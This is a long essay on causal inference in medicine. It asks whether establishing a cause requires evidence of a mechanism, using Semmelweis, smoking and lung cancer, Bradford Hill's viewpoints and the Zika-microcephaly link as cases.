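Semmelweis believed that decaying animal matter entered the mother's blood through the site of the placenta or injuries from the birth, and made the blood decompose. At first he thought this matter came from corpses. In October 1847 a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus took the first bed on the doctors' round, and eleven of the twelve women they examined after her developed the fever. He concluded that matter from living patients could cause it too, and made the staff disinfect their hands before every examination. His account was partly right, but he didn't know about the bacteria responsible, which Louis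 Pasteur cultured from a patient about 30 years later.

He also looked for direct evidence of the mechanism. In nine experiments he put pus and similar fluids into the uteri of rabbits, which died with changes like those of childbed fever. Scholl acknowledges that the experiments were careless. Semmelweis apparently used no control animals, and he gave the rabbits far more of the material than a doctor's hand could carry. Still, his supporter Joseph Skoda thought that successful animal experiments would matter more than further statistics.

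Historians disagree about why most of Semmelweis's colleagues were unconvinced. Stang and colleagues list several reasons, including the prevailing theories that blamed bad air or atmospheric conditions, doctors' unfamiliarity with statistics, Semmelweis's delay in publishing until 1861, and his habit of insulting his opponents. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands* (2025) emphasizes his challenge to established beliefs. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, think the main objection was simply that the washing might not have caused the fall in deaths. They translated an 1850 editorial from the *Gazette médicale de Paris* whose writer accepted that deaths had fallen but pointed out that epidemics of childbed fever come and go, so the fall "could be due to a completely different circumstance". Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, had the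 same doubt. More statistics could have answered it, for example from other hospitals that adopted the washing at different times.

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, cite the episode to support their thesis. On their reading, doctors did not accept that contamination caused childbed fever until germ theory provided a mechanism. Broadbent asks, in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, whether this is a description of what doctors did or advice about what they should have done. If it is only a description, the doctors may have been wrong. If it is advice, it implies that without germ theory we could still reasonably dismiss the evidence for disinfecting hands today, however much had accumulated. Broadbent adds that nobody now accepts Semmelweis's story about decomposing blood, so it can't be our reason for thinking he was right about hands.

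Even the description is doubtful. The James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth* reports that obstetricians adopted antisepsis routinely only in the 1880s, following the surgeon Joseph Lister, when they had almost forgotten Semmelweis. Germ theory seems to have led doctors to the same practice independently, rather than by persuading them that Semmelweis's figures were sound.

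Defenders of the thesis have a better reply than the original one. Auker-Howlett (2020), in *Evidence evaluation and the epistemology of causality in medicine*, argues that if Semmelweis had excluded the other plausible explanations, he had also shown that some mechanism linked unwashed hands to the fever. His colleagues should then have counted his results as evidence against the bad-air theory, instead of using the theory to dismiss them. This answers Broadbent's objection, but it also means the statistics alone could have been enough to establish the cause.

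Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate, as Scholl does, the claim that washing in chlorine prevented deaths from the claim that matter from corpses caused them. If traces of chlorine on the doctors' hands had somehow cured the fever, the first claim would be true and the second false, but the death rates would be the same. By early 1849 the evidence for the first claim was very strong, and repeating the result elsewhere would probably have established it without biological evidence. Establishing the second claim required something like the rabbit experiments, done properly. Scholl thinks such experiments could have shown a mechanism acceptable by the standards of 1850, decades before germ theory.

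### Smoking and lung cancer

Between 1922 and 1947, recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 to 9,287 a year. Better diagnosis explained some of the rise but probably not all of it. The two main suspected causes were tobacco and air pollution from cars, tarred roads and coal fires.

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill compared 709 patients who had lung cancer with 709 who had other diseases. Their study was a case-control study, in which researchers start from the disease and look back for possible causes. Interviewers at 20 London hospitals questioned each lung cancer patient and another patient of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital.

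| | Men with lung cancer | Men with other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |
| Share who had never smoked regularly | 0.3% | 4.2% |

Nearly every man in both groups smoked, but there were about 324 smokers for each non-smoker among the men with lung cancer and only 23 in the comparison group, a 14-fold difference. This figure is very uncertain because the first group had only two non-smokers. Heavy smoking was also more common among the men with lung cancer, at 26% compared with 13%, according to an editorial, *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950).

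Doll and Hill checked several rival explanations. More of the lung cancer patients came from outside London, but this difference disappeared among patients in the district hospitals. To check the patients' memories, the interviewers questioned 50 of them again at least six months later, and the answers were consistent enough to show general trends. Interviewers who expected a link with smoking might also have recorded more smoking for patients they thought had lung cancer. But some of these patients turned out not to have the disease, and their smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group.

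Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer. Doll recalls being surprised by the "great reluctance" of most scientists and doctors to agree (Thun, 2005, *When truth is unwelcome*).

A study that records smoking before anyone falls ill does not depend on what patients remember. In 1951 Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to British doctors, and about 40,700 replied. Over the first four and a half years, the annual death rate from lung cancer among men aged 35 and over rose steadily with the amount they smoked.

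| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men per year | Compared with non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 7 | 1 |
| Light smokers | 47 | 7 times |
| Moderate smokers | 86 | 12 times |
| Heavy smokers | 166 | 24 times |

Doll and Peto's *Mortality in relation to smoking* (1976) reported on 20 years of follow-up, during which 10,072 of the 34,440 men died. Smokers were still more than 10 times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer, and the heaviest smokers more than 22 times. Doll and Peto also looked at men who quit, because a smoker's excess risk should decline after quitting if smoking causes it.

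### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's reply

The most eminent critic was R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a consultant to the tobacco industry. In the late 1950s Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. If so, smoking could be correlated with lung cancer without causing it. Fisher cited data on male twins in Germany, whose smoking habits differed distinctly in about a quarter of the identical pairs and about half of the non-identical pairs. Genes therefore seemed to influence who smoked, but the data included nothing about cancer.

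In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues published a reply that needs only a little algebra. Suppose that Fisher is right and smoking has no effect. Let the risk of lung cancer be a for people without the gene and a + d for people with it. If a share s of smokers and a share n of non-smokers carry the gene, then:

- risk among smokers = a + s × d
- risk among non-smokers = a + n × d

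Smokers have the higher risk, so s must be larger than n. The ratio of the two risks is greatest when a is zero, meaning that only carriers get the disease, and it then equals s/n. If a is above zero, it adds the same amount to both risks and brings the ratio closer to 1. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, and the gene is the whole explanation, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

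This condition is demanding. At most 100% of smokers can carry the gene, so at most one non-smoker in nine can. Even a gene nine times as common among smokers may not be enough. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry the gene, and that it multiplies the risk by 20. If the risk without the gene is 1, the average risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1 among smokers and 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 among non-smokers, so smokers would have only about six times the risk.

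The doctors' figures make Fisher's explanation even less plausible. To account for them, the gene would have to be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, and at least 3.5 times as common among heavy smokers as among light ones. The gene also would not explain the rise in lung cancer since the 1920s, because a population's genes do not change that fast. In 2008 geneticists did find a variant linked to both smoking and lung cancer, but each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30%.

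Cornfield's argument disposes of the most serious rival explanation, a shared genetic cause, without relying on any claim about what smoke does to the lungs. Russo and Williamson had used the possibility of such a cause to illustrate why a correlation is not enough, so this supports their critics. Like any statistical argument, it does use some background knowledge, since someone has to judge that a gene powerful and unevenly distributed enough to explain the whole correlation is unlikely. It doesn't show that no such gene exists, and it allows a weaker one to account for part of the correlation. It also doesn't address other kinds of error, such as faulty memory.

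### The later evidence of mechanisms

Evidence about how smoking causes cancer arrived gradually. In 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues produced skin tumours in mice by painting them with tar from cigarette smoke. This showed that something in the smoke could cause cancer, though in mouse skin rather than human lungs. The body converts benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in cigarette smoke, into a compound that binds to DNA. In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues exposed human cells to this compound and found that it bound most strongly to a few positions in p53, a gene that normally helps to suppress tumours. Mutations in lung cancers often occur at the same positions.

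Howick offers soot, which also contains benzo[a]pyrene, as an older counterexample to the thesis. In 1775 the London surgeon Percivall Pott attributed cancer of the scrotum in chimney sweeps to soot, and chemists did not isolate benzo[a]pyrene from coal tar until the 1930s. But Pott relied on clinical experience and had no comparative study, which weakens the example because a defender of the thesis can deny that he had established even a correlation. Also, by 1915 Japanese researchers had produced tumours by painting coal tar on rabbits' ears, which was evidence of a mechanism before anyone knew which chemical was responsible.

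### When was the claim about smoking established?

To use smoking as a counterexample, a critic must show that the causal claim was established before the mechanism was. Gillies thinks that Doll and Peto had established the causal claim by 1976 at the latest. He and Anya Plutynski, another philosopher of science, say the mechanism was established in the 1980s. Wilde thinks the causal claim was established earlier, citing a 1962 report in which the Royal College of Physicians considered the possibility of a common cause and concluded that smoking was "a cause, in the ordinary sense, of lung cancer". The college also suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. Wilde argues that these measures would have been inappropriate if the claim had not yet been established, because they could have wasted money and damaged public trust if it proved wrong.

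Auker-Howlett replies that acting on a claim takes less evidence than establishing it, so the decision to act proves little. He is right about that, but he understates what the official reports claimed. He says the US Surgeon General's 1964 report confirmed a genuine association, whereas it stated that smoking "is causally related to lung cancer in men". Both panels recommended precautions and also asserted causation.

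A defender of the strong thesis can still respond in two ways. They can argue that the experts claimed causation before it was established, which seems hard to believe given the size of the effect and the failure of Fisher's alternative. Or they can argue, as Auker-Howlett prefers, that by excluding the alternatives epidemiologists had also established that some mechanism existed. On this view, the existence of a mechanism was established earlier than Gillies and Plutynski say. Wilde doubts that epidemiology could do more than make a mechanism plausible. But if Auker-Howlett is right, no history of good statistical studies could count against the thesis, because any studies good enough to establish the cause would also establish that some mechanism existed.

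Williamson's definition of "established" suggests a more neutral way to find the date, by looking for when scientists began to use the claim as evidence for other claims. By 1968 Irving Selikoff and colleagues were taking the effect of smoking into account to work out how much asbestos added to the risk of lung cancer, which favours an early date. But this shows only when researchers began to rely on the claim, and Broadbent's question of whether Semmelweis's colleagues were right applies to these researchers too.

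Both sides also choose their examples knowing which claims turned out to be right. Semmelweis and Doll are famous because they were right, and any policy of accepting claims on statistics alone will look good if we judge it only by its successes. A fairer test would take all the claims that doctors accepted on statistics alone in a given period, including those they later abandoned, and compare their record with that of claims that also had a well-supported mechanism.

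## Sorting evidence into statistical and mechanistic

Running that test would first require sorting the evidence into statistical and mechanistic, which can be hard. In 1892 cholera broke out in Hamburg but largely spared neighbouring Altona, which filtered its water through sand. Robert Koch, who had earlier isolated the cholera bacterium, counted the bacteria in the water before and after filtering. *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) treats the difference between the two cities as evidence of a correlation and Koch's counts as evidence of a mechanism, although the counts are also a comparison.

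### How evidence was obtained and what it is evidence of

In *Mechanistic evidence*, the philosopher of science Phyllis Illari (2011) points out that the term can mean either a particular type of evidence, such as the results of laboratory experiments, or evidence of any type about a mechanism. The Russo-Williamson thesis therefore has two readings. On the first, a review panel needs laboratory studies or something like them as well as trials. On the second, the panel must establish both a correlation and a mechanism, and can use any study that bears on either.

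The first reading assumes that evidence comes in two types. In *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, Marchionni and Reijula (2018) consider four ways of distinguishing the two types and reject all four. One of their examples is the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option they get by doing nothing, such as being registered as an organ donor.

| Proposed contrast between statistical and mechanistic evidence | Problem |
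|---|---|
| They come from different methods | One laboratory experiment can show both that the default effect exists and what produces it |
| One is numerical, the other descriptive | Researchers often infer mechanisms from patterns of correlation |
| One concerns populations, the other individuals | Finding out how common a mechanism is takes statistics |
| One concerns large-scale causes, the other small-scale ones | Mechanisms need not be on a smaller scale than their effects, and there is no obvious scale at which to stop |

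The thesis is easier to defend if "mechanistic" describes what the evidence is evidence of. It then doesn't depend on any of these contrasts, and aspirin is no longer a straightforward counterexample, since trials can also be evidence of a mechanism. Clarke and colleagues, who include Russo, Williamson and Illari, read it this way. The thesis is also not a claim about what causation is. As EBM+ points out, needing evidence of two things to establish a cause doesn't mean that causation itself consists of two things.

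Illari also asks which mechanism the evidence must concern and how much of it researchers need. Illari concludes that two weaker versions of the thesis are worth supporting but the stronger ones are not.

### A trial that bears on both

Suppose researchers randomly assign 10,000 patients to a new drug or a placebo to find out whether the drug prevents strokes, and also measure the patients' blood pressure. (All the figures are invented.)

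| | 5,000 patients on placebo | 5,000 patients on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in blood pressure | None | Down 10 points |
| Strokes over five years | 200 | 140 |

The stroke counts are evidence about the correlation between the drug and strokes. The blood pressure readings are evidence about whether the drug lowers blood pressure, which is one step of a possible mechanism. Randomisation protects both comparisons from confounding.

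Randomization doesn't protect the next step, from lower blood pressure to fewer strokes, against confounding, because the trial didn't randomly assign patients' blood pressure. If the patients on the drug whose pressure fell most had the fewest strokes, the reason may be that they remembered their pills and also looked after themselves in other ways. Most of the evidence for this step has to come from other studies.

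If those studies show that a 10-point fall prevents about a quarter of strokes, the mechanism accounts for 50 of the 60 strokes that the drug seems to have prevented, and chance could easily explain the other 10. If the drug had lowered pressure by only 2 points, the mechanism would account for about 10 strokes. Chance would be unlikely to explain the other 50, so probably either the drug also prevents strokes in another way or the trial was flawed.

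Parkkinen and colleagues call a trial like this a mixed study because it measures the supposed cause and effect together and also reveals a feature of the mechanism. If the researchers had measured only blood pressure, the trial would be a mechanistic study of the claim that the drug prevents strokes, but a clinical study of the claim that it lowers blood pressure. How a study is classified therefore depends on which claim it is meant to support.

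### Mechanistic experiments as smaller comparisons

The blood pressure readings are evidence of a mechanism, but they are also difference-making evidence, because they come from comparing patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Much laboratory work relies on the same kind of comparison. To find out what a gene does, biologists disable it in some mice and compare them with ordinary mice.

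Marchionni and Reijula conclude that mechanistic evidence is difference-making evidence about the parts of a causal pathway. They illustrate this with the "broken windows" theory, the idea that visible signs of minor crime encourage serious crime because they suggest that nobody enforces the law. In a policy experiment, researchers might randomly choose neighbourhoods for stricter policing of minor offences and then measure serious crime. In a mechanism experiment, they might randomise the visual cues instead. Both experiments test whether changing one variable makes a difference to another, but they test different pairs of variables.

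One reply is that a list of a mechanism's steps can miss how those steps are organised. Suppose the stroke drug lowers blood pressure only in younger patients, while blood pressure affects strokes only in older ones. Studies of each step would find an average effect, yet the drug would prevent no strokes by this route, because no patient has both steps. This can happen, but researchers can detect it with further comparisons that estimate each effect separately for younger and older patients, which is the kind of solution that Marchionni and Reijula recommend.

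Another reply is that a mechanism is continuous. Pressing a car's accelerator makes the car go faster through combustion and torque, and on this view, measuring more variables between the pedal and the speed does not capture how that happens. Marchionni and Reijula answer that even in medicine, researchers often cannot observe this continuity directly. It is also hard to see what physical continuity would mean for a social norm.

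They are right about most research, but direct observation can add new information. If an X-ray shows a break in a pacemaker's lead, the doctor can explain why the signal isn't reaching the heart without a comparison group. The doctor does need to know how pacemakers work, and engineers presumably learned some of that from comparisons, but the location of the break comes from the X-ray.

The objection therefore weakens the idea of two types of evidence more than it weakens the thesis read in terms of objects. Even if all mechanistic evidence came from comparisons, researchers might still have to establish that a mechanism exists. The philosopher Stefan Dragulinescu even thinks that the importance of difference-making evidence about mechanisms supports the thesis. Reviewers should still learn from the objection that a laboratory comparison can go wrong in the same ways as a clinical one, as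 Semmelweis's rabbit experiments did.

### Mechanistic reasoning

Howick makes a different distinction, between describing a mechanism and mechanistic reasoning, which is a chain of inferences from the treatment, through all the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that matters to patients. He argues that mechanistic reasoning can be evidence that a treatment works, but a description of a mechanism, even a true one, is not. For example, knowing how the heart pumps blood gives us no evidence about a heart drug until someone works out what the drug will do to the pumping.

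Evidence of a mechanism supports the conclusion that the mechanism exists or has some feature. Mechanistic reasoning starts from the mechanism and draws a conclusion about the patient's outcome. In the invented trial, the blood pressure readings are evidence of a mechanism. If the researchers had stopped there and concluded that the drug must prevent strokes, they would have been using mechanistic reasoning.

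Such reasoning can fail even when the evidence behind it is fairly good. Parkkinen and colleagues give the example of dalcetrapib, a drug that raises the ratio of HDL to LDL cholesterol. There was arguably good mechanistic evidence that this would lower the risk of heart disease, but a randomised trial found no significant effect. Later research suggested that the drug helped patients with one genetic profile and harmed patients with another. Howick also cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

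Howick nevertheless accepts mechanistic reasoning if it has no obvious gaps and allows for the complexity of the body. His example is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can obstruct the airway. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, so it should help patients breathe, and a later trial found that it did. Howick thinks the trial may have been unnecessary. But clinical studies had already shown that the treatment had no severe side effects and did not make the condition worse, so the reasoning depended on statistics too.

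Marchionni and Reijula add a third category, mechanistic knowledge, meaning what scientists already know or suspect about mechanisms in general. Psychologists have at least three theories of the default effect. People may want to avoid the effort of choosing, they may take the default as a recommendation, or they may dislike giving up what the default offers. None of these theories is evidence of why the employees of a particular company keep its default pension plan, and getting that evidence requires studying those employees.

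### Whether the thesis still requires anything

If a trial can be evidence of a mechanism, a large and well-run trial might establish both the correlation and the mechanism by itself. The thesis would then seem to require nothing that EBM doesn't already require. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga observes in *Evidence of effectiveness* that this would make the thesis "methodologically similar" to the view that statistics are enough. Howick's related worry about circularity is that he can't see how to infer a mechanism from a trial without assuming that every effect must have one.

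Williamson replies that clinical studies establish a mechanism only under several conditions:

- There are enough independent studies of good quality, and enough of them agree.
- The correlation is large enough, given the quality of the studies, to exclude bias and confounding.
- Researchers have excluded fishing, time trends and non-causal connections such as overlapping meanings.
- No other evidence suggests that a suitable mechanism is absent.

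If all these conditions hold, either A causes B or B causes A, and in both cases some mechanism must link them. The order of events can then show which is the cause. Williamson says the conditions are very rarely met. He offers only one possible example from IARC's many evaluations, the finding that mists from strong inorganic acids cause cancer. In other cases, researchers need further evidence of a mechanism.

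Williamson also argues that the thesis and current EBM lead to different verdicts. In 2002 IARC had only limited evidence from human studies that aristolochic acid, found in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer, and did not consider the claim established. Some years later the human evidence was still limited, but the mechanistic evidence had become strong, and IARC changed its verdict. In the other direction, one randomised trial seemed to show that prayers said in 2000 had shortened hospital stays between 1990 and 1996. Williamson rejects the result because established science rules out a mechanism that works backwards in time.

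This reply only partly succeeds. IARC's record is a poor guide to how often drug trials meet the conditions, because nobody can ethically randomly assign people to receive a suspected carcinogen. When studies do meet the conditions, the mechanism adds no support, because researchers infer the mechanism by ruling out every explanation except causation. Howick is therefore right that the support for the causal claim comes from the statistics, although the inference isn't circular, since none of the conditions assumes that A causes B.

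To check the last condition, reviewers do have to look beyond the trials for evidence that no mechanism could exist. Howick would reject the prayer trial for its statistical flaws alone, but a trial with no visible flaws could still report an impossible effect by chance.

Stegenga prefers a more demanding version of the thesis, in which mechanistic evidence must be about the causal chain itself. That would answer the objection that the thesis is trivial, but aspirin would again be a counterexample. A more modest version seems preferable, in which a causal claim needs either studies good enough to rule out every serious rival explanation or weaker studies together with other evidence of a mechanism. In both cases, reviewers should check for evidence against a mechanism.

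### Sorting the evidence without counting it twice

Stegenga also proposes combining the evidence using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. Before a trial, knowledge of mechanisms helps set the probability that a drug works, and the trial result then raises or lowers it. Each piece of evidence should enter the calculation only once.

The earlier example of 10,000 drugs shows how a panel can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. A drug that had passed one trial had a 27% chance of working, and separate evidence of a mechanism raised this to 59%. A panel that has only the trial might infer from the result that the drug must have some mechanism, and then count that mechanism as separate evidence of the same strength. It would also arrive at 59%, even though its only evidence is the trial, which supports a figure of 27%.

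A reviewer can avoid this mistake by sorting results in four steps:

1. Write down the claim, including the cause, the effect and the population.
2. Divide it into the correlation and the steps of the proposed mechanism.
3. Note which part each result bears on. A single study may have several results.
4. Mark the results that share patients, data or assumptions, because one error could undermine them all.

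For the claim that the invented drug prevents strokes, the list might look like this.

| Result | What it bears on | Independent of the trial's stroke counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke counts in the trial | The correlation, and indirectly whether some mechanism exists | – |
| Blood pressure readings in the trial | The step from the drug to lower pressure | No, same patients and staff |
| A separate study of blood pressure and strokes | The step from lower pressure to fewer strokes | Yes, but it may have confounders of its own |
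| A laboratory experiment that blocks the drug's target in animals | How the drug lowers pressure | Yes, but animals may differ from people |
| A review article that infers a mechanism from the trial | Nothing new | No |

The blood pressure readings belong in the table because they show a step in the mechanism that the stroke counts cannot. But if the staff knew which patients were on the drug and gave them better care, that care could have distorted both results, though it could not have affected the animal experiment.

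## Judging plausibility and coherence with Bradford Hill's viewpoints

After sorting their evidence, reviewers still have to decide whether it supports a causal claim. Many use the nine viewpoints that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill offered to specialists in occupational medicine in *The Environment and Disease* (1965). Hill, who had studied smoking with Richard Doll, wanted to help them judge, for example, whether dust in a workshop was causing the lung disease they saw there.

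| Viewpoint | Question | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Difference-making |
| Consistency | Have different researchers found the association in different places and by different methods? | Difference-making |
| Specificity | Is the association limited to particular people and diseases? | Difference-making |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the disease? | Difference-making |
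| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Difference-making |
| Plausibility | Does current biology offer a way for the exposure to cause the disease? | Mechanism |
| Coherence | Does the causal claim conflict with known facts about the disease? | Both |
| Experiment | Does the disease become rarer when somebody removes the exposure? | Difference-making |
| Analogy | Does a similar exposure cause a similar disease? | Mechanism, indirectly |

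The last column is a rough guide and isn't Hill's own, but *How do medical researchers make causal inferences?* by Dammann, Poston and Thagard makes a similar distinction. It counts plausibility, coherence and analogy as the viewpoints that rely on background theory.

People often call the nine viewpoints criteria, but Hill did not believe in hard-and-fast rules of evidence and said that none of the nine "can be required as a *sine qua non*". He meant them to help judge whether anything else explains the facts as well as causation does. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* (Fedak, Bernal and colleagues, 2015) points out that epidemiologists now generally do require one of them, temporality, because an effect can't come before its cause.

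Hill's best example of doing without a mechanism is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national death rates, one would have died of lung cancer and almost certainly none of nasal cancer. Deaths from other cancers and other causes were about normal, and all the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Men who joined after the refinery changed some of its methods in 1923 had no nasal cancer and no excess of lung cancer. Nobody had identified the chemical responsible, and until shortly before Hill wrote, no animal experiment had supported the link. He still accepted this "wholly statistical evidence" as proof of a grave hazard.

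Supporters of the Russo-Williamson thesis also cite Hill. *Protocol* (2025), the plan for a review of face masks that combines both kinds of evidence, recalls that Hill did not think his own successful trial of streptomycin established that the drug was effective against tuberculosis, because evidence of how bacteria become resistant undermined that claim. This is compatible with his view of nickel, because he let mechanistic evidence count against a causal claim without requiring any in its favour. He had mechanistic evidence against the claim about streptomycin, but hardly any mechanistic evidence at all about nickel.

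### Fitting a mechanism and not contradicting the facts

A causal claim is plausible, in Hill's sense, if biology offers some way for it to be true. He thought this helpful but was convinced that "we cannot demand" it, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. In a prize essay on statistics, one 19th-century writer gave as an example of an absurd inference a passenger on an emigrant ship who blames his typhus on vermin carried by the other passengers, but body lice do spread typhus. Doctors also had no biological support when they first suspected that rubella in pregnancy harms the fetus.

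Coherence means that the claim should not seriously conflict with what is generally known about the disease. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer fitted the rise in the disease as cigarettes became popular and the higher death rate among men. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* distinguishes plausibility, which depends on whether you can imagine a mechanism that would have produced the results, from coherence, which depends on whether the results fit established theory, assuming that theory is correct.

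A claim can do well on coherence and badly on plausibility, or the reverse. The nickel hazard conflicted with nothing known about cancer, but nobody could say how it worked. Fisher's proposed gene for both smoking and lung cancer was easy to imagine, but it could not explain why lung cancer had risen so fast.

Hill himself blurred the distinction between plausibility and coherence. He put laboratory findings, such as airway damage in smokers and skin tumours in animals treated with substances from smoke, under coherence, but most assessors today would probably put them under plausibility. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) find the two so poorly separated that they see limited use for coherence. That goes too far, because the objection to Fisher's gene is useful and has little to do with biological mechanisms. Coherence can still mislead, however,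 when the "known facts" are wrong. Semmelweis's results conflicted with the theory that bad air caused childbed fever, but the theory was wrong.

### Three ways to misjudge them

Biology is so complicated that somebody can nearly always find a mechanism after seeing the result. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, observe that many epidemiologists elaborate on a possible mechanism as if having one made their study better. Bloodletting once had both an association and a theory behind it, since fevers fell in patients whom doctors bled and the theory of the four humours explained why they should.

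In a 2026 blog post, the physician Edzard Ernst proposed giving plausibility a formal place in EBM and rating it as high when someone can sketch a pathway consistent with science. This is too generous, because doctors could have sketched such a pathway for the heart-rhythm drugs that killed patients. A better test is whether an equally good story could have explained the opposite result. For example, one could explain a higher rate of lung cancer among coffee drinkers by pointing to constituents of coffee that damage DNA, and a lower rate by pointing to its antioxidants. A story like that should count for almost nothing until it has correctly predicted something new, such as which patients will be affected.

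The second mistake is to treat the absence of a known mechanism as evidence that there isn't one. Ernst makes this mistake when he says that plausibility is low if no pathway can be sketched. Homeopathy, his main target, is implausible for a different reason. Many of its remedies are so dilute that none of the original substance is left, so the claim that they work conflicts with chemistry.

Hill did not require plausibility, but others do. Under the German Nutrition Society's method for grading links between diet and disease, described in *Protein intake and cardiovascular diseases* (2025), biological plausibility "must be given in any case". Without it, a finding as striking as Hill's could apparently not be graded even as "possible". The rule is easier to defend in nutrition than in most fields, because people who eat differently also differ in many other ways and the associations are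 usually small. Still, it would be better to require a mechanism only when confounding remains a serious possibility.

A real conflict with established science is a reason to suspect a finding, but it doesn't show what went wrong. When some studies linked the electromagnetic fields around power lines to cancer, physicists and engineers often replied that the findings must be wrong because they contradicted other sciences. In *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, Savitz (2021) objects that if the association was spurious, the error had to lie in the studies, such as in how researchers chose participants or measured exposure. On this view, a study gets no "validity bonus" for agreeing with biology and no deduction for disagreeing. Savitz is right about where the error must be, but we can have good reason to believe that a study contains an error before we find it,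 as with the trial of prayers that supposedly worked backwards in time.

The third mistake is to score plausibility and coherence as if they were independent. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* (2019) gives one point for each viewpoint satisfied and treats a total of 4 to 6 as moderate confidence and 7 to 9 as high. Suppose an exposure has earned five points, for strength, consistency, temporality, gradient and experiment. A study in mice then shows how the exposure might work, and the assessor awards one point for plausibility and another for coherence. That single finding raises confidence from moderate to high. Taken literally, the scheme would also allow an exposure that came after the disease to score eight points and be rated high.

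Assessors can argue the case in words instead of assigning points. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects* (2026) applies the viewpoints to suspected psychiatric effects of a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and describes such evaluations as "narrative and interpretative". Acknowledging that interpretation is involved is more candid than reporting a total out of nine, but it leaves open how to combine the viewpoints.

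### Explanatory coherence

Hill never explained how to combine his viewpoints. Dammann and colleagues think the viewpoints are best understood as helping us find the best explanation of all the evidence together, an idea that *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* (2009) had also defended. On Dammann and colleagues' account, we should accept a causal claim if it belongs to the explanation that fits best with everything else we know. They call this fit explanatory coherence, and Hill's coherence is only one of the things that contribute to it.

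They use a computer program called ECHO to calculate the fit:

1. The user lists the observations, the hypotheses and what explains what.
2. A hypothesis and whatever it explains support each other. If several assumptions are needed to explain something, each gets less support.
3. Hypotheses that contradict each other, or that compete to explain the same thing, weaken each other.
4. Observations get some support of their own, so that a neat theory cannot easily override them.
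5. The program adjusts all the levels of support repeatedly until they settle, then accepts whatever ends above zero and rejects whatever ends below.

This addresses two of the mistakes, because a finding enters the network only once, even if it fits several of Hill's viewpoints, and an invented story that depends on four untested assumptions gets less support than one that depends on none.

Dammann and colleagues tried the program on the claim that Zika virus infection during pregnancy causes microcephaly, an abnormally small head, in the baby. The program accepted the claim and rejected the alternative, "some other cause". But the alternative had little chance, because the input listed only one observation that it explained, which was that nobody had yet published results from experiments on infected pregnant animals. Counting this gap in the research as evidence for the alternative repeats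 the second mistake. A serious alternative, such as a pollutant in the areas where Zika was spreading, would also have explained why infection and microcephaly occurred together in Brazil, but the input did not include that explanation.

The claim about Zika is correct, but the example shows how much the answer depends on what the user enters. Dammann has since argued that this kind of coherence can justify health measures even without randomised trials. That seems reasonable when somebody has made the best possible case for each rival claim, but risky when the rivals were included only to be rejected.

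### Marking the case of Zika

Zika is also a good case for marking plausibility and coherence by hand. The table gives examples of findings, some real and some hypothetical, that would receive each mark.

| Mark | Plausibility | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Researchers find the virus in affected brains and show that it kills the cells from which the brain grows | Affected babies appear far from the outbreak, born to women who had briefly visited it |
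| Weak | The virus might reach the fetus, but nobody has tested this | Microcephaly rises during the outbreak, but so do other suspected causes |
| None | Nobody knows how the virus behaves in the body | There are no reliable records of microcephaly |
| Negative | Good experiments show that the virus cannot infect a fetus | Microcephaly rises just as much in places the virus never reached |

Plausibility is easier to judge by going through the mechanism one step at a time, as the European Union's *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* recommends for chemicals that interfere with hormones. Zika virus has to pass from mother to fetus, enter the brain, and damage enough cells to stunt the brain's growth. By 2016 researchers had found the virus in brain tissue and shown that it infects the precursors of brain cells, killing some and making others grow abnormally. Animal studies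 also showed that it tends to attack nervous tissue. No animal experiment in pregnancy had yet shown the last step, from damaged cells to a small brain, but ordinary knowledge of how brains develop is almost enough to support it, so plausibility deserves a strong mark.

Coherence deserves a fairly strong mark. Microcephaly affects only about 6 in 10,000 live births in the United States, yet doctors there were reporting it in babies whose mothers had made short trips to countries with Zika. A pollutant in Brazil would not easily explain those cases. The mark would be higher if someone had counted all the women who made such trips, because doctors are more likely to report affected babies than unaffected ones.

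Other findings belong under other viewpoints. In one Brazilian study, ultrasound showed abnormalities in the fetuses of 12 of 42 infected women and of none of 16 uninfected women. If infection made no difference, all 12 would be in the infected group by chance only about once in 80 times. This is evidence for the strength of the association, so it should not also raise the rating for plausibility. The fact that rubella also causes birth defects belongs under analogy.

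### Molecular evidence

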